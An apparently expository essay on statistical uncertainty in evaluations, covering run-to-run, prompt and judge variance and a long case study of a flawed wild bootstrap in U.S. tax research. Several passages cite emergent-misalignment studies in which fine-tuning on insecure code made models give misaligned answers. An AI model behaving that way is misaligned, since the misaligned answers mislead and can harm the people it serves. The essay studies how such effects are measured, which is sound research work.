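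In other studies, variation between runs is no larger than variation from other sources. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that scores on mathematics problems varied by 0.3 points across three training runs. Retesting fixed checkpoints with new sampling seeds gave SDs of 0.2 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, the SD between runs was 0.62 to 0.97 points on a measure of text overlap. The 95% interval for a single run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of test items.

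### Three runs barely measure the spread

All these figures are themselves uncertain, because most come from three to five runs. The SD of the three Greek scores is 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval for the true SD of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The calculation assumes that run scores follow a bell curve. The squared sample SD, multiplied by the number of runs minus one and divided by the true variance, then follows a known distribution called chi-squared. From its percentiles one can work out how far the true SD could plausibly be from the estimate:

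| Runs | Lower end of 95% interval | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × estimated SD | 32 × estimated SD |
| 3 | 0.52 × | 6.3 × |
| 5 | 0.60 × | 2.9 × |
| 10 | 0.69 × | 1.8 × |
| 20 | 0.76 × | 1.5 × |

The upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end because a few runs can easily have similar scores by chance. Similar scores from three trained models are therefore quite weak evidence that the recipe is stable. The Greek scores also may not fit the bell-curve assumption, since two runs nearly agree and one is far below them, as would happen if runs fell into two groups.

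Two runs give almost no information about the spread between runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with two seeds each. They measured the effect as a difference in average alignment score, on a scale from 0 to 10. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. The SD of these two numbers is 0.96, and the 95% confidence interval for the SD across seeds runs from 0.4 to 31 points.

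The direction of the effect is clear in this example, but for three of the other models, the effect was statistically significant with only one of the two seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

It is just as hard to show that one recipe is less stable than another. In Han's study, the SD for the short answers with hedges is 4.6 times the SD for the rewritten answers. With three runs each, two equally variable recipes would produce SDs at least that far apart about 9% of the time. The contrast with the long originals is stronger. The ratio there is about 17, and a gap that large would arise in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. Even allowing for the six possible pairs, the data probably affected the spread.

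### Prompts and sampled answers

The variation from prompts and answers is much easier to measure, because it doesn't require training anything. Wang calls the variation from sampled answers *prediction noise* and the variation from the choice of questions *data noise*. Wang measures both for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests, using the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Wang calculates prediction noise from how much this difference varies among repeated answers to the same question, and data noise from how much its average varies from question to question.

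The estimate of data variance needs a correction because averaging five answers per question still leaves some noise, which looks like a real difference between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, skipping the correction put the estimate off by about 70%. Adding more questions didn't help, because the same error occurs on every question.

At ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, Wang usually found more prediction noise, which comes from sampling answers, than data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at 0.2 and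 prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same.

When prediction noise dominates, a researcher can detect much smaller differences by sampling more answers. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models solve about half of them and give one answer per problem, their overall scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this threshold to 8 points. Averaging many answers per problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

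Wang also gives a rule of thumb for studies with one answer per question: the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. If the rule carried over to alignment tests, 50 prompts and a 20% rate of bad answers would give a standard error of 5.7 points. But Wang studied only tests with correct answers, where models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions. Models with different kinds of misalignment may have fewer failures in common.

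The choice of prompts can matter far more in alignment research. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Wang's data noise covers only the variation from drawing questions at random, so an interval based on those eight questions would not account for this 14-point difference.

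A large set of questions can also contain few that are really different. Han's 8,139 questions come from only 264 templates. Training on rewritten answers instead of the long originals raised the answer rate by 2.34 points, and resampling whole templates gives that difference a standard error of about 0.6. Variation between runs contributes only about 0.3, judging by the spread of the six runs. But variation between runs can also be the larger source of error. In the Greek study, the authors estimate that it was about twice the error from the choice of questions.

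Variation between training runs takes a lot of compute to measure, because question-level results can't be used in the same way as for prediction noise. The noise from sampling answers is independent from one question to the next, so every question provides separate evidence about it. In an example of Wang's with 100 questions and five repeats, using the question-level results made the estimated noise variance about 500 times more stable than using the five overall scores. This method isn't valid for training seeds, because one seed can raise or lower the scores on many questions together. Five runs then provide only five observations of that shared shift, however many questions the test has.

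Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds added no noise beyond that from the questions and answers, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on one test of factual questions, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

### The judge and its instructions

A different judge might score the same answers differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much this matters for a safety test called AILuminate. Three judges classified each of 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of its instructions and three temperatures, and repeated every combination eight times, for a total of 50,760 judgements.

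Disagreement between judges about particular responses made up 43.9% of the variance in these judgements. The wording of the judge's instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. Most responses were clearly safe, and the disagreement came from the few borderline cases. The 43.9% is a rough figure, since a statistical model designed for yes-or-no outcomes put the share at 87%. The figure for wording doesn't cover the questions put to the tested models, and Messing regards it as a lower bound because a language model wrote the variants as paraphrases of one another.

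Having the same judge score the completions again doesn't reveal this kind of error. When Schreiber and Goldstein did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, 94% of the scores were identical. But its agreement with another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Messing then compared ordinary 95% intervals, which reflect only the variation between items under one setup, with intervals that include the other sources. On the safety test, the ordinary intervals had coverage of 80%, against 93% for the fuller ones. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, the figures were 49% and 93%. To see why more data makes this worse, consider the main terms in the variance of an average score:

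$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item×judge}}^2}{N M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{N V M R}$$

Here N is the number of items, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeats. More items shrink every term except the one for wording. This includes the term for disagreement about particular responses, because a judge's odd verdicts on individual items average out. Messing treats a judge's overall strictness as a fixed choice and leaves it out of this formula. If we instead treat the judge as one of many the researchers could have used, strictness adds another term that only more judges can reduce.

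Suppose, as an invented example, that scores have an SD of 40 points between items and judges' average strictness has an SD of 2 points. An ordinary 95% interval from one judge's scores would then contain the model's average score across judges 92% of the time with 100 items, 71% with 1,000 and 30% with 10,000. Coverage falls because adding items narrows the interval around the score this particular judge would give, without reducing the error from that judge's strictness.

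Much of this error cancels when a study compares two recipes using the same judge, because a strict judge is strict with both. Han used two automated detectors to count how often models included required warnings in investment advice. The stricter detector found them in 27.6% of cases for the original model and 6.1% after the change of style. The other found them in 36.4% and 14.0%. The detectors differ by eight or nine points on each model, but the drop is about 22 points with either one.

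The same two detectors gave different estimates for another intervention, which trained a model to include the warnings. The trained model's rate was 94.5% with the strict detector and 95.2% with the loose one, and the estimated effects were 67 and 59 points. Both rates are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference on the trained model, so the gap between the estimated effects comes mostly from the detectors' different rates for the original model. Han could not confirm afterwards which checkpoint had produced each set of responses, but the comparison between the detectors is still valid because both scored the same text.

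Results can also depend on the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Bakman and colleagues moved theirs from 50 to 90 and found that the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five thresholds to 509,453 scored answers, and at every threshold more than 96% of 75 runs changed in the same direction. These checks support claims about direction, but an effect could halve in size and still pass them, so they are less useful for judging an interval around its magnitude. Domingues and colleagues calculated each effect separately under two judges and then averaged the results, so the two estimates can also be compared.

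### What more data can reduce

The table shows which sources of error in an estimated effect shrink as a study collects more of each kind of data, assuming new prompts are similar in kind to the old ones.

| Source of error | More answers per prompt | More prompts | More runs | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | |
| Judge's errors on individual answers | shrinks | shrinks | shrinks | |
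| Effect differing from prompt to prompt | no change | shrinks | no change | |
| A run's quirks on particular prompts | no change | shrinks | shrinks | |
| Overall differences between runs | no change | no change | shrinks | |
| Training data that all runs share | no change | no change | no change | new training data |
| Judge, instructions or threshold favouring one recipe | no change | no change | no change | other judges and wordings, human ratings |
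| Prompts unlike those of interest | no change | no change | no change | a different set of prompts |

A small pilot can show how best to use additional computing time. Han would gain the most precision from questions based on new templates, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos would gain the most from more runs. Sampling more answers to each question would help neither study, because the models gave essentially the same answer every time.

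## What happens when resampling holds fixed something that really varies?

A bootstrap measures variation only in what it redraws. If part of an estimate comes out the same in every resample, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in that part. Macroeconomists used a bootstrap with this flaw in many papers during the 2010s. Jentsch and Lunsford (2019) name 11 of them in *Asymptotically Valid Bootstrap Inference for Proxy SVARs*. The best documented case is a study of tax cuts in the United States.

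### How the tax study worked

The effect of a tax cut is hard to learn from historical data because governments often change taxes in response to the economy. Mertens and Ravn (2013), in *The Dynamic Effects of Personal and Corporate Income Tax Changes*, started from a list of American tax changes that the economists Christina and David Romer had compiled from historical records. They kept only the changes that the Romers had judged unrelated to the state of the economy and that took effect within a quarter of becoming law, and they separated personal from corporate income taxes. Only 13 of the 224 quarters they analysed contained such a change in personal taxes, and only 16 contained one in corporate taxes.

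The estimation had three steps.

1. They fitted a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of seven variables from the values of all seven in the previous four quarters. The variables included the two tax rates, output and government spending. The part of a quarter's value that the model fails to predict is the *residual*.
2. They compared the residuals with the list of tax changes. The list is an imperfect record of the true tax shocks, so they used it as a *proxy*, a series that moves with the tax shocks but not with other shocks to the economy. If output is unexpectedly high in quarters when the proxy shows a tax cut, the cut probably raised it.
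3. They used the autoregression to project the effect over the following quarters. Economists call the resulting path an *impulse response*.

With a single tax, the estimate from the second step is a ratio:

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_t m_t\, u_t^{\text{output}}}{\sum_t m_t\, u_t^{\text{tax}}}$$

Here m_t is the proxy in quarter t, and the two u's are the residuals of output and of the tax rate. The ratio gives the immediate change in output per one-point change in the tax rate. With two taxes the formula is longer and needs an extra assumption, but it still depends on sums of products like these.

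Mertens and Ravn estimated that cutting the average personal tax rate by one percentage point raises output per person by 1.4% immediately and by up to 1.8% after three quarters. For corporate taxes, the figures were 0.4% immediately and 0.6% after a year. Their 95% intervals indicated that both taxes had a real effect on output.

### Why flipping signs barely changes the estimate

Those intervals came from a *wild bootstrap*. For each quarter t, it multiplies all of that quarter's residuals and proxies by a random sign η_t, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then builds an artificial history from the resulting residuals and repeats the estimation.

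There were sensible reasons to choose this method. Economic data have calm and volatile periods, and flipping a residual's sign doesn't change its size or date, so volatile periods stay volatile. *Bootstrapping Autoregressions with Conditional Heteroskedasticity of Unknown Form* (Gonçalves and Kilian, 2004) had proved the method valid for the coefficients of an autoregression with changing volatility. The method also can't produce an artificial history without any tax changes, which ordinary resampling could do when so few quarters contain one.

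The trouble is that the same sign multiplies both the proxy and the residual, so it cancels out of their product:

$$(\eta_t m_t)(\eta_t u_t) = \eta_t^2\, m_t u_t = m_t u_t$$

Suppose the proxy is −1 in some quarter and the output residual is 0.8, so their product is −0.8. Flipping both signs gives 1 and −0.8, and the product is still −0.8. Both sums in the ratio therefore stay the same, and the estimated immediate effect is identical in every resample. The squared residuals don't change either, so the residuals' estimated variances also stay the same.

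The coefficients of the autoregression do not have this problem because they depend on how a residual relates to earlier quarters. Residuals from two different quarters get separate signs, so their product changes sign in about half of the resamples. This is why Gonçalves and Kilian's proof was correct but did not extend to the immediate effect of a tax cut.

In practice, the estimate of the immediate effect still varies slightly between resamples, because the analyst refits the autoregression to each artificial history and the new residuals differ a little from the flipped ones. But as the amount of data grows, this variation shrinks faster than the estimate's true error. The interval becomes ever narrower relative to that error, and the probability that it contains the true immediate effect tends to zero.

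In *Proxy SVARs*, Jentsch and Lunsford (2016) measured coverage by simulating an economy with two variables and known effects. The table shows the share of 95% intervals that contained the true immediate effect, given as a range where the share differed between the two variables.

| Periods of data | Wild bootstrap, random signs | Wild bootstrap, normal multipliers | Moving-block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
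| 100 | 28–29% | 99–100% | 88–90% |
| 250 | 16–18% | 99–100% | 92% |
| 500 | 12–13% | 99–100% | 93–94% |
| 1,000 | 7–10% | 99% | 93% |

If the estimate follows a bell curve and the interval is centred on it, coverage of 17% means the interval is about nine times too narrow. With 1,000 periods, it is about 18 times too narrow.

Coverage was better for effects in later periods, which depend more on the autoregression's coefficients. With 250 periods of data, coverage for one variable rose from 18% for the immediate effect to 92% one period later, because the immediate effect had almost no influence on that variable afterwards. For the other variable, it rose from 16% to 59% after one period and 84% after five.

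The third column of the table comes from replacing the random signs with draws from a normal distribution. The multiplier enters each product only through its square, so the bootstrap variance of the average product over T periods is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta^2)}{T} \times \overline{(mu)^2} \qquad \text{compared with a true variance of} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\left[\,\overline{(mu)^2} - \left(\overline{mu}\right)^2\right]$$

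if the periods are independent, where the bar means an average over periods. Var(η²) is 0 for random signs and 2 for normal multipliers. Normal multipliers therefore give at least twice the true variance, and the intervals are too wide. No single multiplier works in general, because the right value of Var(η²) depends on the data.

In *Inference in VARs with Conditional Heteroskedasticity of Unknown Form* (2014, final version 2016), Brüggemann, Jentsch and Trenkler proved that the wild bootstrap is invalid for any result that depends on the variances and covariances of the residuals, even when volatility is constant and the periods are independent. They also proved that the *pairwise bootstrap*, which resamples each period's values together with the earlier values that predict them, is invalid when volatility changes. Jentsch and Lunsford (2022) extended the proof for the wild bootstrap to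 models with proxies. They showed that when the wild bootstrap multiplies the residuals by random signs, the interval leaves out all of the uncertainty in these covariances in large samples.

### The moving-block bootstrap

Drawing whole quarters with replacement, keeping each quarter's residuals and proxies together, lets the sums in the ratio vary between resamples. But drawing quarters one at a time would scatter the volatile ones, which tend to cluster. In the tax data, a residual helps predict almost nothing about the sign of the next one, but the sizes of neighbouring residuals are correlated, at 0.26 for the personal tax rate and 0.29 for the corporate rate.

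A *moving-block bootstrap* keeps neighbours together by drawing blocks of consecutive quarters. Jentsch and Lunsford applied it to the tax data as follows.

1. Fit the autoregression, and list the residuals of the 224 quarters next to the proxies for the same quarters.
2. Form every possible block of 19 consecutive quarters. The first block covers quarters 1 to 19, the second covers quarters 2 to 20, and so on, up to 206 overlapping blocks.
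3. Draw 12 blocks with replacement, join them end to end, and drop the last four quarters to get back to 224.
4. Adjust the drawn residuals and the non-zero proxies so that they average zero over all possible draws.
5. Take the real data for the four quarters before the sample, and generate an artificial history from there with the estimated autoregression and the drawn residuals.
6. Repeat the whole estimation on this history, and record the impulse response.
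7. Do all this 10,000 times, and take percentiles of the recorded responses.

Brüggemann and colleagues proved that this kind of bootstrap is valid for autoregressions without proxies, and Jentsch and Lunsford proved it for autoregressions with them. Both proofs apply in the limit as the sample grows, with block length also growing but much more slowly. With limited data, the blocks must be long enough to avoid breaking up volatile periods but short enough to leave enough distinct blocks to draw from. The length of 19 quarters comes from a rule of thumb that sets it at about five times the fourth root of the sample size.

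One worry was that a resample might contain no tax changes. About a quarter of the blocks have no change in personal taxes, so the chance of drawing 12 such blocks in a row is less than one in ten million. All 10,000 resamples contained at least three changes of each kind.

### The dispute over the tax results

When Jentsch and Lunsford repeated the tax study with this bootstrap, all the intervals became much wider. They mostly reported 68% intervals, which extend about one standard error on either side of an estimate, because the 95% intervals were too wide to support any conclusion. In their online appendix, the graph of the 95% intervals for output needs an axis from −40% to 40%.

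Even the 68% intervals included zero for output, employment, hours worked, unemployment and investment. At its peak, the effect of a personal tax cut on output had a 68% interval from −0.3% to 2.8% under one version of the extra assumption, and from −2.9% to 4.0% under another. The effects that remained significant at this level included an immediate fall in personal tax revenue and a later rise in purchases of durable goods. In their 2019 comment, Jentsch and Lunsford conclude that tax changes had no statistically significant effect on output, labour or investment. The effects could still be nonzero, since both intervals for output also contain Mertens and Ravn's estimate of 1.8%.

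Mertens and Ravn (2018) replied under the same title as their original study. They accept that their wild bootstrap is not generally valid and that valid intervals are generally wider, but not that the evidence for an effect disappears.

Mertens and Ravn's first objection concerns the extra assumption, which is needed to separate personal from corporate taxes because legislators often change both at once. They argue that the wider of the two intervals above is for a personal tax cut combined with a change in corporate taxes, and that the narrower one isolates the personal tax. This seems right, and it removes the widest intervals from consideration, but the narrower interval still includes zero.

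They then tried two other methods that are valid in large samples. The delta method calculates a standard error from a formula, and a parametric bootstrap draws all the model's parameters from a normal distribution. Under both methods, the 68% intervals for output excluded zero in some quarters.

Small changes to the block bootstrap also affected the result. Mertens and Ravn had already subtracted the average from the non-zero proxies, and Jentsch and Lunsford's procedure centred them again. Without this second centring, the 68% block intervals excluded zero in the first few quarters.

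Another change was to use *Hall's interval*, which flips the percentile interval around the estimate, so if the percentile interval extends further below the estimate, Hall's extends further above it. With an estimate of 1.8%, a percentile interval from −0.3% to 2.8% becomes a Hall interval of about 0.8% to 3.9%. Mertens and Ravn's Hall intervals were far from zero, but Jentsch and Lunsford found in simulations that Hall's intervals are in general no more accurate than percentile intervals for impulse responses. When two standard intervals from the same resamples disagree this much, the sample is probably too small to choose between them using large-sample theory.

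Mertens and Ravn suspect that the main problem is weak proxies. In some resamples the proxy hardly moves with the tax rate, so the estimate's denominator is close to zero and the estimate can become very large. They compared the methods in four other studies, measuring the strength of each proxy with an F-statistic, where a value below 10 is a common warning sign of a weak proxy. In a study of economic uncertainty with an F-statistic of 22.3, the wild and block bootstraps gave nearly the same 68% intervals. In a study of oil supply with an F-statistic of 4.3, the wild intervals were clearly the narrowest. An invalid bootstrap can therefore give a reasonable interval when the part it holds fixed contributes little to the total uncertainty.

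In their reply, Mertens and Ravn make a good case that Jentsch and Lunsford's conclusion depended on details of their method. But the reply's intervals for the tax data are 68% intervals, so it doesn't restore the strength of the original finding. If a tax cut had no effect on output in a given quarter, a valid 68% interval would exclude zero about one time in three, compared with one in 20 for a valid 95% interval. Mertens and Ravn also cite other studies that find effects of tax changes without using a wild bootstrap, so the effect may well be real, but their original study is weaker evidence for it than its intervals implied.

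### Valid methods can also undercover

A method proven to work in the limit can still give poor intervals in small samples. In the simulations above, the block bootstrap's 95% intervals had coverage of only 88–90% with 100 periods of data. In another simulation, where effects faded slowly, Jentsch and Lunsford found that coverage for effects 20 periods ahead was about 78% with 400 periods of data and close to 95% with 2,000. Coverage falls short partly because long blocks don't vary enough from one resample to the next. Brüggemann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about most of the methods they tested, including the block bootstrap.

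*An Alternative Bootstrap for Proxy Vector Autoregressions* (Bruns and Lütkepohl, 2022) proposed a method for smaller samples. It assumes that the proxy is either zero or a multiple of the true shock plus random noise. It draws single periods with replacement and generates new proxy values from this model. In simulations with 100 periods of data, its 90% intervals had coverage closer to 90% than the block bootstrap's and were usually about as wide.

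The new method does not account for clusters of volatile periods, and it lacks the block bootstrap's large-sample guarantee when they occur. In simulations with such clusters, though, the block bootstrap had no clear advantage with up to 500 periods. The new method also requires a reasonable model of the proxy.

Bruns and Lütkepohl also report that wild bootstrap intervals are often too wide. This seems to contradict the tax case, but they used normal multipliers, while Mertens and Ravn used random signs.

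### Resampling prompts holds the models fixed

A prompt-level interval has the same flaw when researchers use it for the difference between two recipes. Leaving aside sampling noise and quirks on particular prompts, we can write the rate of bad answers from run r on prompt p as

$$y_{rp} = \mu_p + a_r$$

where μ_p is the recipe's average rate on that prompt and a_r is the amount by which this run differs from the recipe's average. Now draw P prompts with replacement and average the run's scores on them:

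$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p^*} y_{rp^*} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p^*}\mu_{p^*} + a_r$$

The first term on the right changes with the prompts drawn, but a_r is the same in every resample, just as the product of proxy and residual was. If a seed produces a model with five percentage points more bad answers than is typical for its recipe, all 10,000 resamples include those five points. The interval is then centred too high, and its width does not account for the error.

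More data makes this worse, as it did for the wild bootstrap. In the earlier invented study with four runs per recipe, the prompt-level interval covered the difference between recipes 38% of the time with 500 prompts. With 5,000 prompts, it would cover the difference about 13% of the time.

The flaw in the wild bootstrap was harder to notice than the flaw in a bootstrap over prompts, which clearly doesn't retrain the models. Mertens and Ravn multiplied the proxies and residuals by random numbers, which changed the data in every resample but not the quantity calculated from them. According to Jentsch and Lunsford, Mertens and Ravn presented it as an advantage that their method accounted for the uncertainty from using proxies. Jose and Stastny's pooled bootstrap has a similar flaw, because each run keeps roughly the same share of every resample.

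An analyst could detect both problems by recording each part of the estimate in every resample and checking how much it varies. In the tax study, the immediate effect would have been almost constant. In a training study, the analyst can check the gap between two runs of the same recipe. Under the simple model above, that gap is exactly the same in every resample of the prompts, although two newly trained models would have a different gap.

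### Training runs are repeatable and economic history is not

Pala (2026) writes in *Control VAR* that economists have to make informed guesses because they lack experiments. No one can rerun the American economy from 1950 to 2006 with different shocks, so economists have to build artificial histories from pieces of the real one. The result depends on how long the pieces are and how economists adjust them.

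Alignment researchers can usually train another model. A new seed gives a new draw of the random choices in training, so researchers can observe the variation between runs directly and don't need blocks. They also decide which recipe each run follows, so they don't need a proxy to work out what the intervention was. Most of the tax dispute therefore has no counterpart in a training study.

However, a new seed changes only what the seed controls. For example, to include variation from the teacher's data, van der Weijden and colleagues would have had to generate a new dataset for each student.

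Alignment researchers also have far fewer observations than Mertens and Ravn, who had 224 quarters of data. Training studies often have three to five runs per recipe, so a proof about very large samples offers little reassurance.

For the largest models, even a second training run may cost too much. A developer with one run is in much the same position as an economist who has only one history of an economy to study. The run may have many checkpoints, but each one develops from the last, as each quarter of the economy does.

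## When does small-sample bias move the whole interval off the true effect?

The wild bootstrap failed because its intervals were too narrow. An interval can also have a reasonable width but be in the wrong place, because the estimate it is built around is *biased*, meaning too high or too low on average across repeated studies. Macroeconomists encountered this problem with impulse responses in the 1990s, and their standard bootstrap made it worse by adding the bias a second time.

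### Why the bootstrap adds the bias twice

The simplest autoregression predicts a variable from its own previous value:

$$y_t = c + \rho\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here c is a constant, ε_t is the shock in period t, and ρ is the *persistence*, the share of a shock that remains one period later. After h periods the remaining share is ρ^h. If ρ is 0.9, about 35% of a shock remains after ten periods.

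In a short series, the usual estimate of ρ tends to be too low. The analyst has to estimate the variable's long-run average from the same data, and a persistent variable can spend most of a short sample on one side of its true average. The sample average then lies on that side too, so the variable seems to return to its average faster than it really does. A standard approximation of the bias, due to Kendall (1954), is −(1 + 3ρ)/T for a series of T periods. With ρ = 0.9 and T = 50, the bias is about −0.074, so the estimates average about 0.826.

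The bootstrap then treats the estimate, 0.826, as the true persistence. It generates artificial histories with that persistence and estimates the persistence of each one. These estimates are also biased, by about −0.070, so they average 0.756.

| | Persistence | Share of a shock left after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.900 | 0.35 |
| Average estimate | 0.826 | 0.15 |
| Average bootstrap estimate | 0.756 | 0.06 |

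The last column is the persistence raised to the tenth power. This isn't quite the average estimated response, because the average of a power differs from the power of an average, but it shows how large the problem is. In this example, a percentile interval would lie around 0.06, when the estimate from the data is 0.15 and the true response is 0.35.

### Kilian's correction

The bootstrap also offers a way to measure the bias, because the analyst knows the persistence that generated the artificial histories. Here the estimates fell from 0.826 to 0.756, which suggests a bias of −0.070, close to the true −0.074. Kilian (1998), in *Small-Sample Confidence Intervals For Impulse Response Functions*, built a corrected bootstrap on this idea. Grabowski, Staszewska-Bystrova and Winker (2018), in *Skewness-Adjusted Bootstrap Confidence Intervals and Confidence Bands for Impulse Response Functions*,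 set out the procedure in detail:

1. Fit the autoregression. Estimate the bias in its coefficients, either from a first round of artificial histories or from a formula.
2. Subtract the bias. In the example, 0.826 becomes 0.896. If the corrected model would be one in which shocks never fade, shrink the correction until they do. If the original estimate already implies this, make no correction.
3. Compute the residuals of the corrected model, centre them on zero, and scale them up slightly, since fitting a model makes its residuals too small.
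4. Generate an artificial history from the corrected model, drawing residuals with replacement.
5. Estimate the coefficients from this history and correct them for bias as well. In the example, they average 0.822 before this correction and 0.891 after it.
6. Calculate the impulse response from the corrected coefficients.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 about 2,000 times, and take percentiles of the responses.

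Step 2 corrects for the bias in the original estimate, and step 5 corrects for the bias that the bootstrap adds. With a persistence of 0.891, the share of the shock left after ten periods is 0.32, much closer than 0.06 to the true share of 0.35.

Kilian found in simulations that the corrected intervals tended to be more accurate than those from the standard bootstrap. Grabowski and colleagues tested the method on a range of two-variable models, some extremely persistent, and compared it with Hall's flipped interval, using the bias-corrected bootstrap for both. The table gives results for 95% intervals when the analyst knows how many lags the model needs. The typical error is the root mean squared gap between actual coverage and 95%, in percentage points.

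| Periods | Kilian: average coverage | Kilian: typical error | Hall: average coverage | Hall: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 5 | 89% | 12 |
| 50 | 95% | 4 | 90% | 10 |
| 100 | 95% | 3 | 92% | 9 |
| 200 | 95% | 2 | 93% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1 | 94% | 4 |

The averages make Kilian's method look better than it is, because coverage that is too high in some models offsets coverage that is too low in others. Grabowski and colleagues found individual coverage rates from below 80% to around 99% across the settings and methods they tried.

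They also proposed reversing the skew of the bootstrap coefficients, on top of the bias correction. Estimates of persistence are skewed as well as biased, with a long tail of low values, so an interval should extend further upwards than downwards. With 50 periods, this refinement cut the typical error from 3.9 points to 1.8, but the intervals were 43% wider on average.

### An interval that never contains the true value

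Benkwitz, Lütkepohl and Wolters (1999) warned in *Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Impulse Responses of German Monetary Systems* that the standard percentile interval can have zero coverage in large samples, whatever confidence level the analyst chooses.

Suppose a variable has no persistence, so ρ and ρ², the share of a shock left after two periods, are both zero. Estimates of ρ will fall slightly above or below zero, but their squares are always positive. Every bootstrap value of ρ² is therefore positive, so even a 99.9% percentile interval will exclude the true value of zero. With more data, the lower end will get closer to zero but never reach it.

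Benkwitz and colleagues preferred Hall's interval because they thought Kilian's correction had unclear large-sample properties and was unsuitable for the many economic series that drift without settling around an average. Hall's interval does have the better theoretical argument. If the bootstrap estimates are too low by some amount, flipping them around the original estimate raises the interval by the same amount.

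Flipping the interval only works if the bias in the bootstrap is as large as the bias in the original estimate. For persistence, the two biases are nearly equal, at −0.070 and −0.074. For the response after ten periods, the original estimate is too low by 0.20, but the bootstrap lowers it by only another 0.09, so flipping moves the centre from 0.15 to about 0.23, well short of the true value of 0.35. Kilian's method does better because it corrects the persistence before converting it into a response. Simulations by Grabowski and colleagues support this.

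Another option, the *studentised* interval, divides each bootstrap error by a standard error calculated from the same resample and uses percentiles of these ratios in place of 1.96. In theory this often improves accuracy, but Kilian (1999) found that its accuracy for impulse responses "can be poor and erratic in small samples" (*Finite-sample properties of percentile and percentile-t bootstrap confidence intervals for impulse responses*).

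### How much coverage a bias costs

The damage depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic*, give the formula. If an estimate follows a bell curve whose centre is b standard errors away from the true value, the coverage of a 95% interval is

$$\Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b)$$

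where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to a percentile interval whose bootstrap repeats the bias in full, which puts its centre 2b standard errors from the truth.

| Bias divided by standard error | Coverage of textbook interval | Coverage when the bootstrap adds the bias again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 92% |
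| 0.5 | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | 83% | 48% |
| 2 | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 0% |

A bias of a quarter of a standard error is harmless for most purposes, but a bias of two standard errors makes the interval nearly useless. An analyst who knows an upper limit on the bias can widen the interval to allow for it. If the limit is one standard error, the multiplier on the standard error must rise from 1.96 to 2.65, which makes the interval 35% wider.

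More data helps with some biases and not others. It helps with the bias in the persistence estimate, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of periods, while the standard error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root. By the large-sample formula, the standard error is about 0.062 with 50 periods, so the bias is 1.2 standard errors. With 200 periods, the bias is 0.6 standard errors.

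The bias from a judge that favours one recipe doesn't shrink with more prompts and runs. If the judge inflates an effect by two percentage points, a 95% interval contains the true effect 92% of the time when the standard error is four points, but only 48% of the time when more data has reduced the standard error to one point.

### The dispute over local projections

A vector autoregression (VAR) projects several quarters ahead by applying its one-quarter forecast repeatedly, so small errors can have large effects at long horizons. In 2005 the economist Òscar Jordà proposed *local projections* as an alternative. To find the effect of a tax cut after eight quarters, researchers regress output eight quarters later directly on the tax shock, with a separate regression for each horizon. Jordà argued that this should be more robust when the VAR is not quite the right model.

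In Kilian and Kim's (2011) simulations of small samples, textbook intervals from local projections were often less accurate than VAR intervals from a bias-corrected bootstrap, even though they were wider.

Herbst and Johannsen (2020), in *Bias in Local Projections*, then showed that local projections have a small-sample bias of their own. They looked at the 100 papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant among those citing Jordà. Of these, 71 had applied local projections to data, and the median series had only about 95 periods. Jordà's own simulations had used 300 or more. The approximate bias at horizon h is

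$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{n}\right)\left(\theta_{h+j}+\theta_{h-j}\right), \qquad n = T-h$$

where θ_h is the true response after h periods, and is zero for negative h. The bias at one horizon therefore depends on the responses at all the others. If they all have the same sign, every estimate is biased towards zero.

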